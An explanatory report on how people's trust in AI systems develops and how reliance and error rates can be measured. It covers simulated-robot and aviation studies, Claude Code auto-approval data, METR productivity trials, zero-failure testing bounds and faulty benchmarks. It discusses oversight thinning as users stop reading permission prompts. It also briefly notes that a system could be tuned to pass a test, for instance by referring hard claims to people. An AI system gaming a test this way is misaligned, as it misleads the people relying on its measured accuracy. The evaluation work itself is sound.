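Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, studied a longer run of good performance in simulated time. They asked 110 people, mainly students or people with an academic background, to imagine going on safari for 28 days and leaving their cat at home with a feeding robot. For each imaginary day, participants chose between a safari, which came with pictures and facts about the jungle, and a dull car trip to a village where they could check whether the robot had fed the cat. The robot worked perfectly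 for three weeks, then failed on three consecutive days in the fourth. Participants rated their trust from 0 to 10 before the trip and after each simulated week.

| | Before | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust | 5.0 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| Average checks per week | – | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

Nearly four-fifths of the rise in trust came in the first simulated week. Between the first and third weeks, trust rose by only 0.6 points, but the number of checks continued to fall, dropping 28% from 3.2 to 2.3. Someone looking only at the trust ratings would have thought little was changing.

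After the malfunction, trust fell below its starting level, but checking increased only slightly. This could be partly because participants rated their trust after the malfunction, while the weekly count of checks includes days when the robot still worked. The experiment ended there, so it cannot show whether trust would have recovered.

In the scenario, 64 of the 110 cats died because their owners did not discover the problem in time. Ullrich and colleagues treat this as overtrust. But participants knew the cat was imaginary and that checking meant missing the safari, and some may have skipped checks because the trip was boring. They said they had behaved much as they would in reality, although people aren't always good at predicting how they would act with a real pet at risk.

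Before the trip, half the participants also watched a video of the robot preparing food correctly, and the others watched a video of it failing. Average trust began at 6.5 in the first group and 3.5 in the second. A week of perfect performance narrowed the gap from 3.0 points to 0.8, and it was 0.9 after the third week. The video had no significant effect on how often people checked. Good or bad customer reviews had a smaller effect on initial trust, and that effect disappeared after a week.

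Direct experience therefore replaced most of the first impression within seven simulated days, but a small part remained. Because the weeks were simulated, the participants had no time to forget what had happened or to hear about the robot from other people. The results may be better evidence of how trust changes over 28 trials in quick succession than over a month of use.

### Predicting trust over five sessions

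In *A Predictive Model of Human Trust Evolution Over Time in AI-Based Recommendations*, Fer, Lafond and colleagues (2025) collected trust ratings from 53 volunteers over five sessions, with two days between sessions. In each session, the volunteers judged whether soldiers were present in 30 images. For each image, they made a first decision, saw an AI recommendation and then made a final decision. They rated their trust from 1 to 7 before the first image and after every ten. The day after each session, they received a ranking of their score, and two of the three groups also received information about the AI's performance or explanations of some of its decisions. On this schedule, each person would have finished in about two weeks, although the paper refers to several weeks.

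The researchers used these data to train models that predict a person's next rating. They left out first-session ratings because these varied noticeably more than later ones. A manager who has only a first-session rating therefore has reason to be cautious, since trust is least settled in that period.

The best type of model was a decision tree, which predicts a value by applying a series of simple tests to the data. A version with twelve variables explained about 70% of the variance in the ratings, with a typical error of 0.66 points. The most important variable was the rating that people gave before they saw their first image. The model explained only 52% of the variance without that rating, and 61% without the participant's identification number. Removing any other variable from the full model lowered the figure by at most about two percentage points.

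People gave the initial rating before any experience of the AI, so this is weaker evidence for the importance of first impressions than it appears. The rating mostly reflects lasting differences between people, such as how much they trust machines and whether they tend to choose high numbers on a scale. In the housing study, propensity to trust, as measured by a questionnaire, had no significant effect on trust in the system, though Tolmeijer and colleagues note that the questionnaire measured trust in people.

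The 70% figure also overstates how well the model from Fer and colleagues would predict a new operator's trust. An identification number is useful only if the training data include other ratings from the same person. The model could learn that participant 12 usually answers 5 and predict another 5. To test it on new operators, the researchers would need to exclude all of each test participant's ratings from the training data.

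### What users of a coding agent do with experience

Records of real use cover far more sessions than these experiments. Anthropic's Claude Code is an AI agent that develops software by editing files and running commands. In late 2025 and early 2026, it asked users to approve each action by default. Users could also approve all actions automatically or interrupt the agent while it was working.

According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and the share rose to over 40% by about 750 sessions. Interruptions also became more common, rising from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

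Anthropic interprets the gradual increase in auto-approval as a sign that trust builds steadily. It argues that experienced users still oversee the agent, letting it work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The company has an interest in this conclusion about its own product, but the interpretation is reasonable. A claims handler might similarly stop approving each step of an assessment and instead watch for anything odd.

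A higher interruption rate does not necessarily mean more oversight, however. A user who approves each action can stop a mistake by refusing permission, so she needs to interrupt less. Suppose a new user refuses a bad action in ten of every 100 turns and interrupts in five, while an experienced user approves everything automatically and interrupts in nine. The experienced user interrupts more but steps in less often overall, nine times instead of fifteen. The refusal figures are invented for illustration.

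### Other explanations for the rise in auto-approval

Nobody asked these users how much they trusted the agent, and auto-approval could have risen for several other reasons. One is that it is off by default, so some people may have wanted it from the start but taken a while to find the setting or decide to change it, as Anthropic acknowledges. The gradual curve does not rule this out, because the average across users would still rise smoothly if each user switched once, at a different time.

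The same increase could occur if dissatisfied users left and nobody changed their behaviour. Suppose 100 people start using the agent, of whom 20 always use auto-approval and 80 never do. If 50 of the 80 leave, 20 of the remaining 50 people use auto-approval, so the share rises from 20% to 40%.

The most experienced users were unusually active, and they probably differed from the average newcomer from the beginning. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the figures 152 days later, on 18 February 2026. To reach 750 sessions in that time, a user had to average nearly five a day.

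Some evidence also suggests that beginners give up more readily. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that 19% of novices' sessions that ran into trouble ended in failure with no code written, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. But abandoning a session is different from abandoning the product, and "novice" here means inexperienced at the task rather than with Claude Code.

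Better models may also explain why users rely on the agent more in later sessions. A user's 750th session happens months after her first, perhaps with a newer model that makes fewer mistakes. Anthropic found that its longest turns grew steadily from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, without sharp jumps when new models came out. That suggests that better models were not the only cause of longer turns, but it is not a direct test of auto-approval. The newsletter Latent Space interprets the same data as showing a dip when the number of users suddenly doubled and a recovery when Opus 4.6 came out, which would mean that both the mix of users and the choice of model affected how people used the agent.

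Researchers would need two comparisons to test these explanations. Following the same people over time would control for users leaving, but the models would still improve as those people gained experience. Comparing new and experienced users of the same model in the same week would control for model improvements, but the experienced group would still include only people who had stayed.

Users' tasks also changed. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while writing and data analysis grew from about 10% to 20%. Anthropic also estimates, from the prices of similar freelance jobs, that the value of the average session rose by 27%. Users who give an agent longer jobs have more actions to approve, so they have more reason to automate approval. Harder jobs could also explain the extra interruptions, since they need more human input.

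Some users may have turned off permission requests because they were tired of clicking. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approved 93% of permission requests, and that people pay less attention to them as they approve more. If a user has already stopped reading the requests, turning them off does little to change her oversight.

Later figures on auto-approval will be harder to compare with these. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that from 14 August 2026, new sessions on several plans would start in a mode in which a classifier screens actions. Since then, many people have used the agent without manual approval because that is the default, whether or not they trust it more.

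### Professionals over months of use

The Claude Code data include many professionals, but they don't link each person's trust ratings to their behaviour over time. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) also surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 people and analysed internal usage data, but a single survey cannot show how respondents' trust changed.

Anthropic's usage data show that the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session among its staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. The company used Claude to classify the sessions and judge their success, and reports that the success rate on the staff's most difficult tasks doubled over the same months. If that judgement is roughly right, the staff may have intervened less because there was less to correct. Their trust in the system could have risen, stayed the same or lagged behind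 its improvement.

By 2026, the volume of agents' work had become another reason to check less of it. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports on a later Anthropic study of its workforce, in which agents' combined working hours passed employees' in March and were six times as high by August. The study estimates that even a non-technical employee would need half the working day to read everything their agents produce. Such employees have to leave some outputs unread, even if they trust the agents no more than they did a year earlier.

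An insurer that wants to know whether its handlers' trust is growing would therefore need more than approval rates. It could ask the same handlers to rate their trust every month. Alongside those ratings, it could record how many files they open, how many claims they have to process and when the system or its settings change. It should also keep the ratings of handlers who stop using the system, because they may have trusted it least.

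## Does reported trust predict what operators do with AI outputs?

The evidence that trust ratings predict behaviour is mixed. In one recent experiment, people who reported more trust in an AI system followed its advice somewhat more often, but a study of military pilots found no such link. If the link were strong, the insurer could replace some of its records with a questionnaire, but the answers would indicate only how often operators follow advice, not whether they follow the right advice.

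### Army aviators and automation

In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) compared 17 US Army aviators' trust ratings with their use of automation in a simulator. The aviators averaged about 2,200 flight hours, and each came for a single visit of 90 to 120 minutes. After training, they completed four trials of about five minutes, in which they had to track a target, manage resources, monitor systems and handle communications at the same time. They could hand any of these tasks to automation, which was about 70% accurate in two trials and 90% accurate in the other two.

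The aviators answered a six-item questionnaire on propensity to trust before the trials and Jian's scale after each one. The simulator recorded how they used the automation. Delegation meant switching it on unprompted, and compliance meant switching it on after a prompt, which appeared when performance on a task fell below a set level. Ranes and colleagues used "reliance" for how long the automation stayed on.

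Aviators with a greater propensity to trust automation reported more trust on Jian's scale (*p* = 0.047). But neither questionnaire significantly predicted reliance, delegation or compliance. The type of task mattered more. Across the 68 combinations of aviator and trial, aviators delegated resource management 59 times and tracking 51 times, but communications only 25 times and system monitoring 24 times. They were also more likely to comply with a prompt when they reported a higher workload. An aviator managing three other tasks may switch on the tracking automation regardless of how much she trusts it.

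The automation's accuracy made no significant difference to how much the aviators used it. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators considered both levels of accuracy good enough. Task scores were 1.06 points higher for each additional 10% of time the automation was on.

Ranes and colleagues also found that delegation had a stronger effect on reliance (a coefficient of 0.309) than compliance did (0.193). They plot reliance from 0 to 1. If the coefficients use the same scale, delegation raised the share of time the automation was on by about 31 percentage points, and compliance raised it by about 19. The researchers conclude that people keep automation on longer when they choose to start it themselves.

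That conclusion is uncertain. The coefficients differ by 0.116, and their standard errors are 0.041 and 0.052. If the two estimates are independent, the standard error of the difference is:

√(0.041² + 0.052²) ≈ 0.066

This gives a *p*-value of about 0.08, so the difference could be due to chance. Timing could also explain it, because a prompt appeared only after performance had dropped, which left less of the five minutes for the automation to run.

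### A moderate link in another experiment

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a clearer relationship, with a correlation of 0.425 between people's ratings of how much they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its advice. The ratings explained about 18% of the variance in behaviour. If both measures follow bell curves, there is about a 64% chance that, of two people picked at random, the one with the higher rating also follows the advice more often, compared with 50% if the ratings and behaviour were unrelated.

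This result does not necessarily contradict the aviation study. If each aviator counts once, a study of 17 people has only about a 40% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.425. Ranes and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small. Their results are evidence against a very strong link between trust and use, but a moderate one is still possible.

The questions may also have mattered. People's ratings of their own reliance are closer to behaviour than their answers about whether a system has integrity, an item on Jian's scale.

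### When behaviour changes but ratings do not

*Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* measured both trust and behaviour, using the same colour-judging task as Holland and Neyedli's experiment but without feedback. Over six blocks, the system's reliability again rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell by as much for the other. The 80 participants gave a first answer before they saw each recommendation. The researchers defined dependence as the share of disagreements in which a participant switched to the system's answer.

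Trust did not change significantly in either group, but dependence followed reliability. Dependence rose by about 2 percentage points per block in the first group and fell by about 3 in the second. Neither trend was significant by itself (*p* = 0.15 and 0.05), but the difference between them was (*p* < 0.001).

People can depend more on a more reliable system even if they learn nothing about it. Suppose a participant's first answer is right 70% of the time. When she and the system disagree, she switches 60% of the time if she was wrong and 40% if she was right, because she tends to be less sure of her wrong answers. A perfect system disagrees with her only when she is wrong, so she switches in 60% of disagreements. A system that is right half the time disagrees with her mostly when she is right, so she switches in only 46%. This 14-point difference is similar to the change over six blocks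 in the experiment, but her opinion of the system stays the same, so her trust rating would not be expected to change.

People who give similar ratings can also differ in how well they catch errors. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) asked 363 people to classify ten emails as legitimate or fraudulent. Three of the four groups had help from an AI model that misclassified two of the emails. One of these groups saw only the model's verdict, while another also saw which features it had detected, such as time pressure.

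Trust did not differ significantly among the three groups with AI (*p* = 0.187). But on the emails the model got wrong, people who saw the features were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the verdict. The evidence for this difference is weak (*p* = 0.047), and a second experiment with pictures of sparrows found no significant difference of this kind.

Other self-reports can miss changes too. In *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) tested an AI system that recommends actions when something goes wrong in a simulated formaldehyde plant. They report that it improved performance and reduced workload but may reduce situation awareness, an operator's understanding of what is happening and what is likely to happen next.

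A preprint with the same title, *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (2023), describes the experiment in more detail. Most participants were students, and 25 used the system while 23 worked without it. The group with the system performed better in two of the three scenarios. Its members reported less frustration, but their overall workload score was not significantly lower.

The group with the system scored lower on situation awareness questions asked during each scenario, but the two groups' ratings of their own awareness after each scenario did not differ significantly. The students using the system may therefore have understood less of what was happening without realising it. The preprint calls trust a pivotal factor, but its results include no trust ratings, so the experiment cannot show whether trust was related to awareness or performance.

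### Is it good to follow advice often?

An insurer could measure how often handlers follow the system instead of giving them a questionnaire. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two such measures. The agreement fraction is the share of all final decisions that match the system's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the system's answer.

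Neither count shows whether people were right to follow the advice, a limitation Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies. A handler who follows 95% of recommendations has done very well if the rejected 5% were the system's only errors, but poorly if those were correct and some of the accepted ones were wrong. Claude Code users' approval rates have the same limitation.

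Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures that take correctness into account. Both require the person to answer before seeing the advice. Relative AI reliance concerns cases in which the person was wrong and the advice was right:

relative AI reliance = switches to correct advice / cases with a wrong first answer and correct advice

Relative self-reliance concerns cases in which the person was right and the advice was wrong:

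relative self-reliance = correct answers kept / cases with a correct first answer and wrong advice

Suppose three handlers each assess 100 claims, see the system's recommendations, and then make their final decisions. Initially, each handler and the system are both right on 68 claims and both wrong on 4. Only the system is right on 20, and only the handler is right on 8. No handler changes an answer that the system agrees with.

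| | Handler A | Handler B | Handler C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to correct advice | 14 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Kept a correct answer | 4 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Final decisions matching the system | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Correct final decisions | 86 | 94 | 78 |

All three handlers initially disagree with the system on 28 of the 100 claims and switch to its answer on 18 of them, so they end up agreeing with it 90% of the time. Their final accuracy, however, ranges from 78% to 94%. Handler A usually accepts correct advice, but gives up half of her correct answers when the system contradicts them. She could honestly rate her trust at 6 out of 7, since the system is right on 88 claims and often corrects her mistakes. Her manager would not learn from that rating that she accepts 8 of the system's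 12 errors. She makes 86 correct decisions, two fewer than the system would alone.

A combined score can hide the same weakness. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to an AI's advice raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a nonsignificant difference. An insurer that looked only at the overall score might believe explanations had helped its handlers catch errors.

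### Limits of the two measures

The two measures leave out claims on which the handler and the system agree from the start. *Knowing About Knowing* explains that this agreement does not clearly show reliance, because the person may have reached the same answer independently. But the four claims that the handler and the system both got wrong still lead to wrong payments or refusals. Because these claims are left out, Handler A's relative self-reliance is 0.50, even though she catches only a third of the system's errors.

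Relative self-reliance is also hard to estimate for an accurate system, because few cases count towards it. With 4 successes in 8 cases, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.16 to 0.84. Testers can collect more cases by deliberately inserting errors into the system's outputs.

A low score can result from the best available policy. Suppose nothing in the claim files helps a handler tell when the system is wrong, and the system is right more often than she is. Her best policy is then to follow it every time, which gives her a relative AI reliance of 1 and a relative self-reliance of 0. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore compares people's results with the best results achievable by combining the information in their own predictions and the AI's recommendations.

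Asking for a first answer may also change how people work. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, at least some participants decided before seeing the advice. A handler who normally sees the recommendation as soon as she opens a claim may think less independently at work than in the test. Most of the studies also used novices, so their scores may not apply to professionals.

### Developers who misjudged the benefit of AI

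Operators can be wrong about whether a system helps them at all. METR, which evaluates AI systems' capabilities, tested this in a randomised trial in early 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes the trial, in which 16 experienced software developers worked on real tasks from open-source projects. The researchers randomly chose the tasks on which the developers could use AI.

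Developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but they believed it had made them faster. METR says they overestimated its effect on their time by an average of 40 percentage points, which implies they thought it had saved them about a fifth of their time. Even if the true slowdown was only 2%, they were wrong by more than 20 points.

A developer who finishes a task with AI in two hours doesn't find out how long it would have taken without it. The claims handler has the same problem. She may remember the recommendations that saved her a long search but forget the minutes she spent checking the others. To measure the time saved, her manager could randomly assign some claims to be handled without the system and compare how long the two groups take.

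The 2025 result describes older tools, and METR has since tried to update it. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the 10 developers who had also taken part in the first trial, AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 18%, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the 47 new developers, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase, and both groups' intervals include zero.

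METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers refused to join because they did not want to work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably discouraged others. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI.

Such choices can hide much of the benefit. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would save 10% of the time on eight and 80% on the other two. The average saving is 24%, but if she holds back those two, the trial will measure only 10%. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once or did other work while an agent was busy, which made their time per task hard to measure. METR believes AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, but that the trial provides only very weak evidence of how much more.

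Asking people directly avoids some of these problems, but what they believe may again differ from what would be measured. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and found that the median respondent believed AI made them three times as fast. Median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, gave the lowest estimates of value of any group.

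METR also examined seven respondents who had reported at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could check public results of the work for two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the increase. These seven were extreme cases, so they do not show how far off the typical respondent was.

### What is a trust rating useful for?

A manager can treat a low trust rating as a sign that an operator may stop using a system. The correlation of 0.425 between self-rated reliance and following advice supports this use, though it is too weak to predict what a particular operator will do. The rating is probably more useful when operators are free to ignore the system than when their workload leaves them little choice. A manager who sees a low rating could check whether the operator still opens the recommendations and ask her why she doubts them.

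Software could also respond to low trust. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes showing supporting explanations only when a person's trust is low. This is meant to make people reject correct advice less often, without an equal increase in how often they accept wrong advice. Always showing explanations is risky because people tend to believe plausible ones without examining them closely.

Ratings can also reveal misunderstandings, especially if researchers look at individual answers. In both of Bogani and colleagues' experiments, some participants could correct the features that the AI model had detected. On the statement that the model could perform the task better than a novice, those who did so gave it lower ratings than people who saw only its verdicts. The two groups' overall trust scores did not differ significantly. Correcting the model's mistakes may have made people doubt its ability,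 and averaging over eight statements would partly conceal that doubt.

To find a misunderstanding about accuracy, a manager needs to ask a question whose answer can be compared with an audit. In the earlier example, the insurer's system was right on 60% of claims for treatment abroad. If a handler expects it to be right on 90 of the next 100 such claims, her manager knows what to explain, however she rates her trust on a seven-point scale.

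## How many checked outputs would justify more reliance?

Auditing a system means comparing its outputs with known correct answers. Suppose an expert has now audited the claims handler's thirty recommendations and found all of them correct. In the glass-factory experiment, people's trust settled within about that many outputs. The manager still needs to know how high the system's error rate could be after thirty correct outputs in a row.

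### What thirty correct outputs rule out

Suppose the system has a fixed error rate *p*, and the thirty claims are independent, random picks from those the insurer receives. The probability that *n* recommendations in a row are right is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. A system with an error rate of 2% would get all thirty right 55% of the time. At 5% it would do so 21% of the time, and at 10% about 4% of the time. The perfect run is therefore fairly strong evidence against an error rate of 10%, but weak evidence against 5%.

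Statisticians usually rule out any error rate that would produce such a run less than one time in twenty. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the highest rate that remains possible:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For thirty outputs, the bound is 9.5%. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the data can't show that. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives the same bound for software that reads financial documents. A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of outputs. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) traces the underlying result to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

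The formula also works in reverse to find how many outputs a test needs. The same reasoning gives the numbers in the table for tests that allow one or two errors.

| Error rate to rule out | Outputs needed with no errors | With one error | With two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

The insurer has to choose a column before the test starts. Suppose it plans for 299 outputs, finds one error and then extends the test to 473. A system with an error rate of exactly 1% would then have two chances to pass, and its probability of passing would rise from 5% to 7.6%. Further extensions would raise it again.

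A good system can also fail the test. If its true error rate is 0.5%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of getting 299 outputs right in a row. Allowing one error in 473 outputs raises that chance to 32%. At a true rate of 0.1%, the two chances are 74% and 92%. A failed test therefore shows only that the insurer has not ruled out an error rate above 1%.

Kaur measures evidence differently, by how far a result should shift someone's belief between two error rates. Suppose the manager thinks the system's error rate is equally likely to be 1% or 2%. Thirty correct outputs are 0.74 times as likely at 2% as at 1%, so they lower the probability of a 2% error rate from 50% to about 42%. Kaur calculates that it takes 458 correct outputs to shift the odds by a factor of ten in favor of a 0.5% error rate over a 1% rate.

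*Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) points out that a developer who knows about the test can tune a system to pass it, and suggests that testers could require developers to lock their settings before the test. A claims system could, for example, refer every difficult claim to a person and make recommendations only on the easiest ones. The insurer should therefore record how many claims the system referred, as well as how many it got right.

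### When outputs are not independent

The thirty claims in a session may all have come from the same hospital, on the same form. If the system reads that form correctly once, it will probably do so all thirty times, so the later claims add little information.

Statisticians describe this with a within-session correlation. It is 0 if two outputs from the same session are no more alike than two from different sessions, and 1 if all the outputs in a session are right or wrong together. For sessions of *m* outputs and a correlation of *r*, the design effect is:

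design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

Dividing the number of outputs by the design effect gives the approximate number of independent outputs that would carry as much information. Suppose ten handlers each complete a session of 30 claims, all 300 recommendations are right, and the correlation is 0.1:

design effect = 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9

effective number of outputs = 300 / 3.9 ≈ 77

The upper bound on the error rate is then 3.8%, compared with 1.0% for 300 independent outputs. The insurer would need 39 such sessions, or 1,170 claims, to get back to 1%. Checking three claims in each of 100 sessions would be better, because the design effect is only 1.2 and the bound for those 300 claims is 1.2%.

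The insurer can't estimate the correlation from a test that found no errors, because it can't see whether errors cluster. It could use an earlier audit that did find errors, or pick claims at random from several months of the whole company's work, which makes any clustering less important.

Repeating the same task adds even less. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes testing AI agents six times on each task. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed third, the correlation between attempts at the same task would be about 0.67. Six attempts at one task would then provide as much information about the agent's overall success rate as single attempts at 1.4 separate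 tasks.

### When does checking stop being worth its cost?

Whether 1% is low enough depends on what errors cost. A check is worth making if the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than its own cost. The handler can therefore stop checking when:

error rate × share of errors that checking catches × cost of an uncaught error < cost of a check

Suppose that a check takes £5 of the handler's time, catches 80% of errors, and an uncaught error costs the insurer £500. The threshold is:

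5 / (0.8 × 500) = 0.0125, or 1.25%

A check costs £5 and saves an average of £12 if the error rate is 3%. At an error rate of 1%, it saves only £4, so it isn't worth making. After thirty correct outputs, the error rate could still be 9.5%, and a check would then save an average of £38, so the manager has no grounds for telling the handler to stop checking.

If an expert who catches every error checks 239 outputs in a row and finds them all correct, the upper bound on the error rate falls below 1.25%. The handler's ordinary checks are weaker evidence because she misses a fifth of the errors. If she finds none in 299 claims, the rate of errors she can detect is below 1%, but the full error rate could be up to 1.25%. The insurer would also have to test the handler and the system together to know that she catches 80% of errors.

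The threshold assumes that checking never does harm. If the handler overrules a correct recommendation in 0.5% of checks, at the same cost of £500 each time, the threshold rises to about 1.9%. The formula also leaves out complaints, legal duties to review decisions, and the skill that handlers may lose if they stop reading files. Some of these are hard to express in pounds, but the insurer can still work out how far they would have to move the threshold to change its decision.

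### Rare, severe errors

Some errors can cost far more than the £500 average. Suppose one recommendation in 2,000 wrongly refuses emergency treatment, and each of these errors costs £100,000 in compensation and legal fees. That averages £50 per claim, so a check that costs £5 per claim and catches 80% of these errors would save an average of £40 per claim. But a test of 299 random claims has an 86% chance of including none of these errors, so the system could pass the test and still be too dangerous to leave unchecked.

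A larger random test is an inefficient way to find such errors. If only 2% of claims involve emergency treatment, a random sample of 299 claims would include about six of them. If all the errors are in emergency claims, one error per 2,000 claims overall means an error rate of 2.5% among emergency claims, so a separate test of 119 emergency claims would have a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

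The two kinds of claim also need different limits. For emergency claims, the threshold for stopping checks is:

5 / (0.8 × 100,000) = 0.0000625, or one error in 16,000

The handler would have to check nearly 48,000 emergency claims without finding an error to rule out a higher rate. She should therefore keep checking emergency claims, even if she has enough evidence to stop checking routine ones.

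*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* sets separate limits in this way. The person responsible for the work chooses a tolerable rate for each type of error, and the software may process a document automatically only if it meets all the limits. Each added limit raises the chance that at least one bound is wrong. The insurer could keep that chance at 5% by dividing it among the limits. With two limits, each test would allow a 2.5% chance of error, and ruling out an error rate of 1% would take 368 correct outputs instead of 299.

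Separate limits only work for errors that somebody has thought of. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes a method for errors nobody has anticipated. Testers run the system on randomly drawn inputs and keep updating an upper bound on the probability that the next input will produce a kind of failure they have not yet seen. They stop when the bound falls below a limit they chose in advance. The researchers designed the bound to allow for repeated looks at the data, so testers don't have to fix the number of outputs beforehand.

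A system with a low bound of this kind can still be inaccurate. For example, it could make the same mistake with foreign currencies in 5% of claims and seldom make any other. Knowing this would help the insurer, since it could tell its handlers which claims to check.

### Which cases count?

All these calculations assume that the tested claims are like those the system will handle. That assumption failed in the well-known case of a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software company Epic Systems released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

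Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites for its sepsis prediction model. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it, so a coin toss would score 0.5. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. At the study's alert threshold, the model identified 33% of the patients who developed sepsis, and 88% of its alerts were false.

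Michigan's result was not unusual. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined eleven sets of results from outside Epic and estimated an average AUROC of 0.65, with individual results ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. A hospital therefore could not have known from the average how well the model worked for its own patients.

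The insurer should test the system on its own claims, because its customers, forms and policies differ from those of other companies. The claims should also be recent, since a new type of policy can make last year's results out of date. The simplest method is to pick claims at random from the past few months. A manager who picks them by hand may leave out the messy ones that are hardest to assess.

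A random sample contains hard cases in the right proportion, but often too few to judge the system's performance on them. The insurer can add more hard cases and then correct for the imbalance. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes how to do this by dividing the cases into classes and weighting each class by how often it will occur in use.

In the earlier example, the system was wrong on 2.5% of routine claims and 40% of claims for treatment abroad, which made up a fifth of the total. A test with equal numbers of both would give an error rate of about 21%. The weighted rate is:

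0.8 × 2.5% + 0.2 × 40% = 10%

Weighting can't account for a type of claim that the test left out. It also gives only an average, so the insurer should still decide for each type whether handlers can stop checking.

The length of a task can matter as much as its type. METR measures task length by how long a human expert needs to complete the task. An AI agent's 80% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts it will succeed 80% of the time. The tasks mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Its 80% horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Its 50% horizon was at least 16 hours, but METR considers its measurements unreliable in that range.

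The same model would therefore fail about one in five three-hour tasks, and half of the tasks at some length beyond 16 hours. A team that tested it only on ten-minute jobs would learn little about how it handles a day's work. Even at the 80% horizon, the model would make far more errors than the claims insurer could accept. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

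A test can also go wrong because the answers testers treat as correct are mistaken. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of a popular programming test with 500 problems, each with automatic checks that accept or reject a model's solution. OpenAI's engineers examined 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve, and judged that 59.4% of them had serious faults in the checks or the problem description.

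In 35.5% of the audited problems, the checks required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a function name missing from the description. In another 18.8%, they tested for features that the description didn't specify. The audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the whole test. OpenAI did not audit the problems that o3 solved consistently, where faults may be more or less common.

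Faulty checks make models look worse than they are, but the audit also found that models had evidently been trained on some of the test material, which makes them look better. The test uses public code, and all the leading models that OpenAI examined could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. An insurer has the same problem if it tests a system on old claims that the developer used to train it.

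OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of that test's tasks were broken too.

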